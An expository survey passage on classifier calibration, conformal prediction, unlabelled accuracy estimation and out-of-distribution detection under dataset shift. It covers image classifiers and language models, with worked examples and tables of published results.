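Here are invented figures for one classifier on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 shifted ones:

| Average confidence in the bin | ID images | Accuracy on them | Shifted images | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 55% | 400 | 40% |
| 80% | 300 | 75% | 300 | 55% |
| 98% | 500 | 94% | 300 | 75% |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5% on the ID images and 22.4% on the shifted ones. Under the shift, the classifier's average confidence falls from 85% to 77%, but its accuracy falls more than three times as much, from 80.5% to 55%.

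A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. A classifier that ignores the image and gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10% has an ECE of zero. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which penalises uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones.

Calibration can fail under a covariate shift even though the probability of each label given the image stays the same. Suppose half the ID images that a classifier labels with 80% confidence are sharp and half are blurred, and it is right on 95% of the sharp ones and 65% of the blurred ones. Its average accuracy on these images is 80%, so it is calibrated. If all the images in use are blurred, it is right on only 65% of those it labels with 80% confidence.

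### What a temperature can correct

Temperature scaling is the standard way to calibrate a trained network. It divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p=\text{softmax}(z/T).$$

Logits of 4 and 1 give a confidence of 95%. Dividing them by $T=2$ gives 2 and 0.5, which lowers the confidence to 82%. The largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy does not change. Engineers choose the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out ID images.

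Suppose a two-class classifier always produces logits 3 apart, which makes it 95% confident, but is right on only 82% of ID images. A temperature of 2 corrects this by lowering its confidence to 82%. If it produces the same logits on shifted images but is right on 60% of them, the correct temperature there is 7.4, which can't be determined from the ID images. A compromise of $T=4$ gives a confidence of 68%, which is 14 points too low on ID images and 8 points too high on shifted ones.

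### Eighty kinds of damage

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of how such methods perform as a shift grows. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, including blur, noise and pixelation. They applied each corruption at five levels of severity, producing 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

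They compared ordinary softmax confidence and temperature scaling with ensembles of ten networks and several approximate Bayesian methods. One of these was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions over many such trials. The table shows the ECE that a quarter, half and three quarters of the damaged versions stayed below:

| Method | CIFAR-10: quarter | Half | Three quarters | ImageNet: quarter | Half | Three quarters |
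|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Dropout, last layer only | 6.9% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse with severity for every method. Temperature scaling did well on lightly damaged images, and although its ECE rose steeply as the damage increased, it was still better than no correction. But it made calibration worse on a dataset of 37 million records about online advertisements, where Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical values with random ones. The median ECE there was 11.3% with temperature scaling and 9.7% without.

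Ensembles held up best on both image datasets, and five networks gave most of the benefit. The extra parameters in an ensemble of ten networks don't fully explain its advantage, because single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or heavy damage. On the advertising data, however, dropout had a lower median ECE than ensembles, at 8.5% against 10.0%. On shifted handwritten digits, a Bayesian method called stochastic variational inference had clearly the best Brier score, although it was the least accurate method on ordinary digits.

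Keeping only high-confidence predictions also left many errors. In a test on DNA sequences, the classifier was trained on ten classes of bacteria, and the test data included 60 more. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences on which it was at least 90% confident.

### Natural shifts and pre-trained networks

Artificial damage is easy to grade by severity, but it may not resemble the change in images when a hospital buys a new scanner. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested natural shifts in eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains, and wildlife photographs from new locations. They trained 420 models, some from scratch and others by fine-tuning foundation models such as DINOv2 and CLIP.

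The fine-tuned models were substantially better calibrated under shift, whichever correction the researchers applied afterwards. A separate comparison of model sizes indicated that the improvement came from pre-training rather than from larger networks. Pre-training therefore helps calibration as well as feature-based detection.

The most effective correction for a single network was to add photographs from the Textures dataset to the calibration images, about one for every ten ID images, and then fit the temperature as usual. This improved calibration under shift even for medical images, which have nothing to do with textures. It worked at least as well as a more elaborate method that was designed for shifted data and sets a separate temperature for each image. Adding the textures probably helps by raising the temperature, which lowers confidence on every image.

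That would also explain why, on five of the eight tasks, better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on ID images, much like the compromise temperature of 4 in the example. The same trade-off often appeared when the researchers changed the training instead. For networks trained from scratch, without correcting their outputs afterward, combining two penalties on confident predictions gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and halved it on two of those seven. Once the researchers also corrected the outputs after training, no training method was consistently better than the ordinary one.

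They also tried adjusting the temperature based on how far an image's features were from those of known images, which amounts to using an OOD score to correct confidence. This helped considerably on mammograms, worsened some results on tissue slides, and changed little on several other tasks.

Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models on both ID and shifted images. Fitting a temperature to each model before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while fitting one temperature to the averaged prediction was often better on ID images. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence enough. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with an ordinary temperature for each member, gave the best results overall.

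Pre-training does not remove the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined foundation models for satellite images, using temperature scaling fitted on clear images. Under heavy cloud, the ECE of one group of models was 40.0% before scaling and 40.3% after it. Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

### Calibrating on damaged copies

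If clean images give the wrong temperature, engineers can deliberately damage some labelled images and calibrate on those. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, made five increasingly pixelated copies of their calibration images. One of their methods fits a single temperature to the clean images and all the copies. The other, which they call adaptive, fits a separate temperature to each copy. It then compares the network's average confidence on the images met in use with its average confidence on each copy, and uses the temperature from the closest match. This comparison needs no labels, and 100 images were enough.

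Both methods greatly improved calibration on severely damaged images, including images with kinds of damage absent from the calibration set. Pooling all the copies made calibration worse on lightly damaged images, but the adaptive method mostly avoided this. Using another corruption instead of pixelation made little difference overall, as long as the test images also had artificial damage.

Other shifts gave mixed results, shown here as ECE:

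| Shift | No correction | Temperature from clean images | All copies pooled | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to a newer collection of similar photographs | 8.8% | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| ImageNet to black-and-white sketches | 22.3% | 16.1% | 15.9% | 10.7% |
| Art to clip art | 27.9% | 28.1% | 25.2% | 28.1% |
| Average of 12 such changes of style | 14.0% | 13.9% | 12.5% | 14.3% |

For the change from art to clip art, the adaptive method gave exactly the same ECE as the temperature from clean images. Apparently the network was so confident on clip art that the clean images were the closest match. The method assumes that two sets of images with the same average confidence need the same temperature. That assumption fails when a network is confidently wrong in a way that pixelation does not imitate. Roschewitz and colleagues likewise point out that an earlier method, which calibrates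 on randomly altered images, can only prepare a classifier for shifts that the alterations resemble.

Newer methods reportedly achieve larger gains on the sketches. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that its method, designed for covariate shift, often reduces ECE there to below 15% in networks where it exceeds 55% without correction.

### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction leaves the probabilities as they are and uses them to choose a set of labels. It guarantees how often the set contains the right label. The common version, split conformal prediction, needs $n$ labelled images that the network did not train on. For a guarantee of $1-\alpha$, it works as follows:

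1. For each labelled image, compute a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores and take number $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, as the threshold.
3. For a new image, include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 labelled images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. An image whose labels have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 gets a set of two labels.

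The guarantee follows from the ranks of the scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score for the correct label is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds for any network, though a bad one produces large sets. It does require the data to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) sets out the proof.

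The guarantee holds on average across images, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of image than for others. It also can't help with a semantic shift, because no set made up of "cat" and "dog" contains the right label for an airplane.

For other shifts, a simple bound limits the loss. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "The set contains the right label" is an event, so its probability can't fall by more than this distance, as Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, explain:

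$$\text{coverage under } Q \;\ge\; \text{coverage under } P - d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q).$$

If the target is 90% and the total variation distance is 0.25, coverage can fall to 65% but no lower. It falls to 65% if the shift replaces a quarter of all images, taken from kinds that the sets cover, with images of kinds that they miss. If the sets also cover the replacement kinds, coverage stays at 90% although the distance is still 0.25. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) criticises total variation for ignoring where two distributions differ.

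The bound also holds when the distance is measured between the two distributions of scores. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that this distance can be much smaller than the one between the data distributions, for instance when the shift affects only features that the model ignores. But computing it requires labelled data from after the shift, and if the two score distributions no longer overlap at all, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

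Correia and Louizos measured the loss on damaged ImageNet photographs with a target of 90%:

| Severity | Coverage | Average number of labels in a set | Number needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 58.7% | 3.3 | 80.1 |
| 5 | 29.8% | 3.3 | 338.6 |

The sets barely grow as the damage increases, so a user who judged an image's difficulty by the size of its set would notice almost no change. The last column comes from thresholds chosen using labelled images from after the shift. At the highest severity, a set would need to contain a third of ImageNet's thousand classes to achieve its stated coverage.

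### Reweighting the calibration images

Weighted conformal prediction restores the guarantee under a covariate shift if the user knows the density ratio $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. It gives each calibration score a weight proportional to $w(x)$ and computes the threshold from the weighted scores.

Suppose 90% of the calibration images show daytime scenes and 10% show night scenes, and the prediction sets contain the right label for 95% of the day images and 45% of the night images. Overall coverage is 90%. If half the images in deployment show night scenes, coverage drops to 70%. To correct for this, each calibration image gets a weight, which is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for day images and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night images. The weighted calibration set then has the same mix of day and night as the deployment images, and the threshold rises until coverage is 90% again.

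Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 NASA measurements of noise from wing sections. They created the shift by resampling the data, so they knew the exact ratio. With a target of 90%, coverage fell to 82.2% without weights and was 90.8% with them.

Weighting makes the threshold less stable, because a few heavily weighted images largely determine it. A common rule of thumb gives the effective number of calibration images as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. In the example with day and night scenes, 1,000 images count as only 360.

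The method fails where the calibration data have no support. If they include no night scenes, no weights can make them resemble images taken at night. The new image also gets a weight, which the formula attaches to an infinitely high score. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and the target is 90%, a new image with a weight above 111 has more than a tenth of the total weight. The threshold is then infinite and the set contains every label. Near the edge of the support, the exact ratio therefore produces sets that are valid but uninformative.

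In practice, users must estimate the ratio, usually by training a classifier to distinguish calibration images from unlabelled images seen in use. According to *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026), common estimates are too high in regions where the original data are rare or absent, and coverage can then fall below the target. The paper proposes learning a ratio with an upper limit. In Correia and Louizos's experiment, estimated ratios raised coverage at the highest severity only from 29.8% to 48.2%. Their own weights, also learned from unlabelled shifted images, raised it to 84.0%, with sets of 266 labels on average.

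By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the density ratio is also the best possible OOD score, so anyone who knows it well enough to restore the guarantee already has the ideal detector for that shift.

For data that drift over time, Barber and colleagues avoid the ratio by fixing the weights in advance, for example by giving recent data more weight. On records of Australian electricity use, this kept coverage near 90% through a long period when the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below that. The weights are still a guess about the shift, but a wrong guess does not reduce coverage if the data have not shifted.

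### Estimating accuracy without labels

People who run a classifier usually have plenty of unlabelled data from its current use, but they cannot calculate its current accuracy from these data without making assumptions about the shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even complete knowledge of the labelled training distribution and the new input distribution does not determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy, unless it also determines the new probability of each label given the input.

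For example, suppose a simple test declares patients ill if they cough. In the original data half the patients are ill, and 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy cough, so 55% cough and the test is right for 85%. Later, 83% of patients cough. At least three explanations fit:

| What changed | Share of patients who are ill | Probability of illness given a cough | Accuracy of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
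| More people are ill, and the symptoms of ill and healthy people are as before | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| More people cough, and a cough indicates illness as reliably as before | 70% | 82% | 83% |
| Smoke makes 76% of healthy people cough | 50% | 54% | 57% |

The first row is a label shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The second is a covariate shift. A user who knows which of these shifts has occurred can calculate the accuracy, though for a covariate shift the new inputs must also lie within the support of the old ones. The third row is neither kind of shift, and no number of unlabelled patients would rule it out.

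The result also applies to calibration. If a classifier is calibrated on the new data, its average confidence equals its accuracy there, so a method that could always calibrate from unlabelled data could also always find the accuracy. Moreo (2025) proves in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a perfect solution to either calibration or accuracy prediction would solve the other, as well as the problem of estimating how common each class is.

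Methods that rely on an unproven assumption can still work well. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID images below it equals the classifier's error rate on ID images. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of ID images, and 10% of all ID images have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 30% of new images then fall below 0.7, the estimated accuracy on them is 70%.

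The table compares this method, in a version that uses entropy instead of the largest probability, with two alternatives. One takes the average confidence after temperature scaling as the estimate, and the other uses how often two separately trained networks agree. The figures are average errors in percentage points of accuracy:

| Test data | Average confidence | Agreement of two networks | Thresholded confidence |
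|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial damage | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| 17 groups of living things, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| The same groups, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

In the last row, the classifier must recognise a group of animals from kinds missing from its training data, much as a dog classifier might meet new breeds. The labels still apply, but every method makes far larger errors. A threshold set on ID images gives the right answer only if the share of images below it changes by the same amount as the classifier's error rate. Garg and colleagues show in a simplified model that narrowing the range of inputs within each class is enough to break this link and make the estimate too high.

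## Language models under shift

Language models also provide likelihoods, features and uncertainty estimates. A language model predicts a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which gives the whole passage a probability, and it computes features at every layer. Many models can also give a confidence level for an answer. Researchers have to decide which texts count as in-distribution before they can test whether these signals work better for text than for images.

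### In-distribution relative to what

Anyone can check whether CIFAR-10 contains house numbers. Large language models, however, learn from much of the public internet, where almost any topic or style has probably occurred somewhere. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) gives this as the reason the boundary between ID and OOD has become blurry. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) add in *AP-OOD* that companies often keep their training data secret and train in several phases, such as web text first and examples of helpful answers later. A rude forum post could be typical of the first phase but absent from the last.

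Researchers handle this problem in different ways. Some use a model trained for one narrow task, such as summarising BBC news, and treat that task's training data as the reference distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typing errors, so any misspelt word is OOD. Studies that train a small classifier on a language model's features usually take the classifier's training questions as the reference, even though the language model's own training data may have included the "new" test questions. Studies of calibration often have no reference distribution and instead compare subjects, levels of difficulty or languages.

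### Perplexity

The usual likelihood score for text is perplexity. For a sequence of tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big).$$

If three tokens get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means the text is more likely under the model, as with bits per dimension.

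Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested perplexity on a model that summarises BBC articles and on one that translates English into French. They used the perplexity of the summary or translation that the model wrote. This measures how sure the model is of its output, much like a classifier's softmax confidence, and not how likely the input is. They compared it with the Mahalanobis distance, after averaging the features of all the output's tokens into one vector. Hofmann and colleagues later repeated most of these tests. The table shows AUROCs from both studies:

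| OOD text | Perplexity, Ren | Perplexity, Hofmann | Mahalanobis, Ren | Mahalanobis, Hofmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.424 | 0.417 | 0.944 | 0.627 |
| Summaries: news from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.529 | 0.933 | 0.874 |
| Summaries: casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.779 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
| Translation: law | 0.392 | 0.451 | 0.482 | 0.642 |
| Translation: medicine | 0.363 | 0.731 | 0.784 | 0.782 |
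| Translation: IT | 0.343 | 0.913 | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| Translation: film subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 | 0.935 | 0.867 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles in both studies. Ren and colleagues noticed that their model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this is probably easy to predict, so it can get a low perplexity even though it is unrelated to the article.

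Distance in feature space did much better on summaries, although its advantage on the CNN and Daily Mail articles was far smaller in the second study. This may be because Ren and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to the features of summaries written by people, while Hofmann and colleagues used those of summaries generated by the model.

The translation results for perplexity disagree even more, although both groups trained the same type of network on the same English–French collection. Ren and colleagues trained theirs for two million steps, while Hofmann and colleagues used a different optimiser and trained for 100,000. Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity succeeded in translation because a sentence has few correct translations. An article has many good summaries, so a summariser can be unsure of its wording even when the article is familiar. This explanation is plausible, but it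 does not account for perplexity's failure on translation in Ren and colleagues' earlier study.

None of Ren and colleagues' scores detected the law texts. These texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, so the shift may have been slight.

Ren and colleagues also subtracted the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to general web text. This relative distance raised the AUROC on the CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.944 to 0.958, but lowered it on the law texts from 0.482 to 0.355. General web text was apparently a poor approximation of the law texts' distribution.

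Averaging the features of all the tokens also discards information. In a two-feature example from Hofmann and colleagues, every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The individual tokens are easy to tell apart, but both kinds of text average to (0, 0). Their method, AP-OOD, learns several weighted averages that emphasise different tokens, and it reached 0.935 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. It needs no outliers for training, but they used general web text to choose its settings.

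They also tested the perplexity of the input itself, the closest counterpart to the image experiments. They used Pythia-160M, a small general-purpose language model trained on a large public collection called the Pile. Perplexity detected Twitter posts with an AUROC of 0.992 and articles on long COVID with 0.895, but company annual reports with only 0.483. Annual reports are full of standard phrases, so they may be easy to predict for the same reason that smooth images are. Over five datasets, perplexity still averaged 0.776, compared with 0.678 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.867 for AP-OOD, so feature distance is not always the better choice for text.

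Perplexity reflects how common a text's wording is. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) checked this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* using OLMo, a language model with public training data. Statements to which OLMo assigned low perplexity tended to consist of word sequences that occur often in those data. But a text with rare wording can still be in-distribution.

### A classifier of sentence pairs

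Li and colleagues tested the usual scores from a classifier's logits on BART, a language model trained to classify sentence pairs from the Multi-NLI dataset. Given a premise and a hypothesis, BART predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing the guitar on stage" contradicts "The man is asleep". BART classified 96% of the ID test pairs correctly.

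One OOD dataset was SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions. All four scores had an FPR@95 between 95.0% and 95.7%. A detector that ignored the text would also accept 95% of OOD inputs at this threshold, so these scores carried practically no information about which dataset a pair came from.

SNLI poses the same task as Multi-NLI, with the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift. BART's confidence is justified if it classifies the captions as accurately as its usual texts, and flagging them would then only withhold good answers. FPR@95 can't show whether BART is this accurate, because the metric doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct.

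The other dataset, QNLI, is a better test of unwarranted confidence because BART's three labels do not really fit its task, which is to decide whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question. Li and colleagues put the FPR@95 above 92% in their text, but their table lists 83% to 88%. Even at the lower figures, the detector accepted more than four in five of the question-sentence pairs as in-distribution.

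### Confidence across subjects, difficulty and languages

Language models can also be prompted for the probability that their answer is right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models' confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, but the gap varied by subject. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, where accuracy was 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension.

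The researchers varied difficulty without changing the subject by asking models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probabilities came from life tables. On average, the models gave 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the correct figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%.

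This pattern arises when a model's confidence changes too little with difficulty. A model that answered "60%" every time would be overconfident on all the hard questions and underconfident on all the easy ones. Image classifiers have a similar problem when damage to the images lowers their accuracy more than their confidence. The comparison is limited because the hard and easy questions differ only in a few numbers, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

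Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated on these questions, with an average expected calibration error of 3.7%, compared with 15.0% for the other models. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current models may be even better calibrated.

Calibration also varies with the language of the question. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, gave 23 open models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The questions did not depend on knowledge of a particular culture, so changing the language was close to a pure covariate shift. The models were better calibrated in English than in German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese or Hindi, while the difference between English and French was not statistically significant. The models were also less accurate in the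 other languages, but language was still associated with calibration after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Confident wording can mislead in the same way. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's overconfidence rate, which is based on how often its confidently worded answers are wrong, is 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. Readers of different languages also interpret hedges differently. When Terranova and colleagues asked people to assign probabilities to hedges, Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain phrases higher probabilities than speakers of most of the other languages did.

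On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues got the best calibration from the probabilities the models gave the letters A to D, and the worst from the percentages the models stated. Michael and colleagues found stated percentages slightly better than token probabilities in the three models they compared. Michael and colleagues' prompts asked for reasoning first, which may explain the difference. Once a model has written "therefore the answer is C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, even if the reasoning was doubtful.

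Token probabilities also do worse in free-form answers. The calibration error was 53.7% for the average token probability and 49.0% for confidence expressed in words, so neither was much use. A correct answer can be phrased in many ways, and the average token probability partly measures how predictable the phrasing is.

### Probes for correctness

Researchers also look for signs of error in a language model's features, using a small classifier called a probe. To build one, they collect the model's answers to many questions, mark each as right or wrong, and record the features $h$ at the answer's last token. For a linear probe, they then fit weights $\theta$ and a constant $b$ to the marks:

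$$P(\text{correct}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta^\top h+b)}}.$$

The shift comes from testing a probe on a different dataset from the one used to train it, while the language model stays the same. Some probes predict whether answers are correct, and others predict whether statements written by people are true. For both kinds, AUROC compares the scores of correct answers or true statements with those of wrong answers or false statements.

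*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reviews early results on whether probes transfer. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on statements about several subjects and found that they worked on another subject. When Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with simple negations, such as adding "not", accuracy fell by roughly 20%. Orgad and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a wide variety of question-answering datasets and found that they did not transfer between datasets.

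Azizian and colleagues trained linear probes on seven datasets. Probes trained on any one of three factual-question datasets worked on the other two, but probes for biology and mathematics did not transfer. A probe trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh.

They conclude that the directions for correctness in different tasks are nearly orthogonal, since the cosine similarity between most pairs of probes was below 0.5. This conclusion is too strong, because two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional feature space usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. Probes with a similarity of 0.3 would have a good deal in common, even if not enough for good transfer.

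### What makes probes transfer

M. R. Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspect that ordinary probes learn shortcuts. If short answers in the training set are usually right, a probe can score well by detecting short answers, then fail on a dataset where length is unrelated to correctness.

To prevent this, they add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to predict whether that word fits. Right and wrong answers appear equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the added word predicts the label by itself. They trained small nonlinear probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them on two others:

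| Language model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | Ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-2-2b | With "True" or "False" | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | With "True" or "False" | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With "True" or "False" | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

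The new probes did better in five of the six tests on other datasets. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the balanced labels, which they say remove such shortcuts by construction. But a nonlinear probe can still combine the length of the answer with the added word. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe that classifies "True" as the right word after short answers and "False" as the right word after long ones is then right 70% of the time, though length is its only information about correctness. The balanced labels make the shortcut harder to learn, which may be enough to help. The two kinds of probe also use features from different tokens, so the labels may not be the only cause of the improvement.

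The questions in PopQA are about obscure people and things, and the models often responded by asking for clarification. The automatic grading counted these responses as wrong, which may explain some of the poor results on PopQA.

Probes seem to transfer better in more capable language models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on negation again, using six topics. The probes failed on all six with Llama-2-7B, worked on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This weakens Levinstein and Herrmann's result as evidence about large models. However, the standard for success may be low, since the paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success in a related test on statements joined by "and" or "or".

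Probes on a 70-billion-parameter model still fail under some shifts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.95 when probes are trained and tested on the same dataset, and good transfer among five types of true and false statement. But a probe trained on one of the paper's datasets of lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those statements, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

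Many researchers reply that probes need more varied training data. Bhandari and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2024) and Cho and colleagues (2026) in which training on several datasets together improved transfer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports good transfer for a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes. Azizian and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because a probe trained on six datasets can beat one trained on a single dataset and still do much worse than one trained on the target. When they added the target dataset to the mixture, the probe did almost as well as one trained on that dataset alone. Varied data therefore help most when they include examples similar to the questions the probe will be used on, as with outlier exposure.

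Better training data can't help a probe if true and false statements no longer differ in the model's features. Haller and colleagues tested for this by training new probes on altered statements, so the probes no longer had to transfer. They added typos, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. On a set of simple statements, probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began with an AUROC of at least 0.96, and performance fell as the alterations raised the average perplexity. Performance also fell on three harder datasets, and even on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

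Some of this loss is unavoidable, because enough typing errors make any sentence unreadable, and machine translation can change a sentence's meaning. But the features for some topics, such as marketing, withstood the changes better than those for others, such as history. The amount of pre-training text on a topic did not explain this difference, so adding more may not make the topic's features more robust.

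## Near and far shifts, benchmark scores and wrong answers

A model's calibration gets worse as images become more corrupted, yet in benchmarks, far OOD data is usually easier to detect than near OOD data. These findings seem to conflict because many detectors rely on the model's confidence, which becomes less reliable as the shift grows.

They are compatible because calibration compares confidence with accuracy, while AUROC compares confidence on shifted images with confidence on ID images. The table extends the invented example used earlier to explain calibration error, adding a more severe shift:

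| Images | Shares with 60%, 80% and 98% confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC against ID images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 20%, 30%, 50% | 80.5% | 4.5% | 0.50 |
| Moderate shift | 40%, 30%, 30% | 55% | 22.4% | 0.63 |
| Severe shift | 100%, 0%, 0% | 10% | 50% | 0.90 |

Confidence falls as the shift grows, so detection improves. Accuracy falls faster, so calibration gets worse.

Accuracy is always zero on classes the model wasn't trained on, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. If the model gives far images lower confidence than near ones, the far images are easier to detect and have a smaller calibration error.

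### What makes a shift large

"Near" and "far" suggest a single scale, but there are several ways to measure the size of a shift, and they can disagree. Here are four changes to a collection of cat and dog photographs:

| Change | Visible difference | Total variation distance | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corner pixel of every photograph gets the same shade | Almost none | Close to 1 | None |
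| Static replaces one photograph in ten | Complete, in a tenth of the images | 0.1 | Complete, in a tenth of the images |
| Pencil sketches replace all the photographs | Large | Close to 1 | None |
| Foxes replace the dogs | Small | About 0.5, if half were dogs | New class |

Total variation distance measures how reliably the best possible test could tell the two collections apart, however trivial the difference. In the first row, it is at least 255/256 if one ID photograph in 256 already has that shade in that corner. Distance in feature space also depends on the network, which may place dogs and foxes close together.

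Benchmarks mix these measures. *OpenOOD* (2022) defines near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift and far-OOD data as also having an obvious covariate shift. Its successor, OpenOOD v1.5, sorts ImageNet's OOD datasets into near and far by how badly existing detectors did on them, so the finding that far data are easier on that benchmark is partly a result of the sorting.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that the term "near" is misleading because covariate shifts can be even closer to the training data. For a classifier of apes and bears, a meerkat counts as near OOD, but an ape of an unfamiliar breed is closer.

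### Near and far results

Zhang and colleagues measured these AUROCs in OpenOOD v1.5, with the near-OOD result first in each pair:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.880, 0.907 | 0.803, 0.778 | 0.760, 0.852 |
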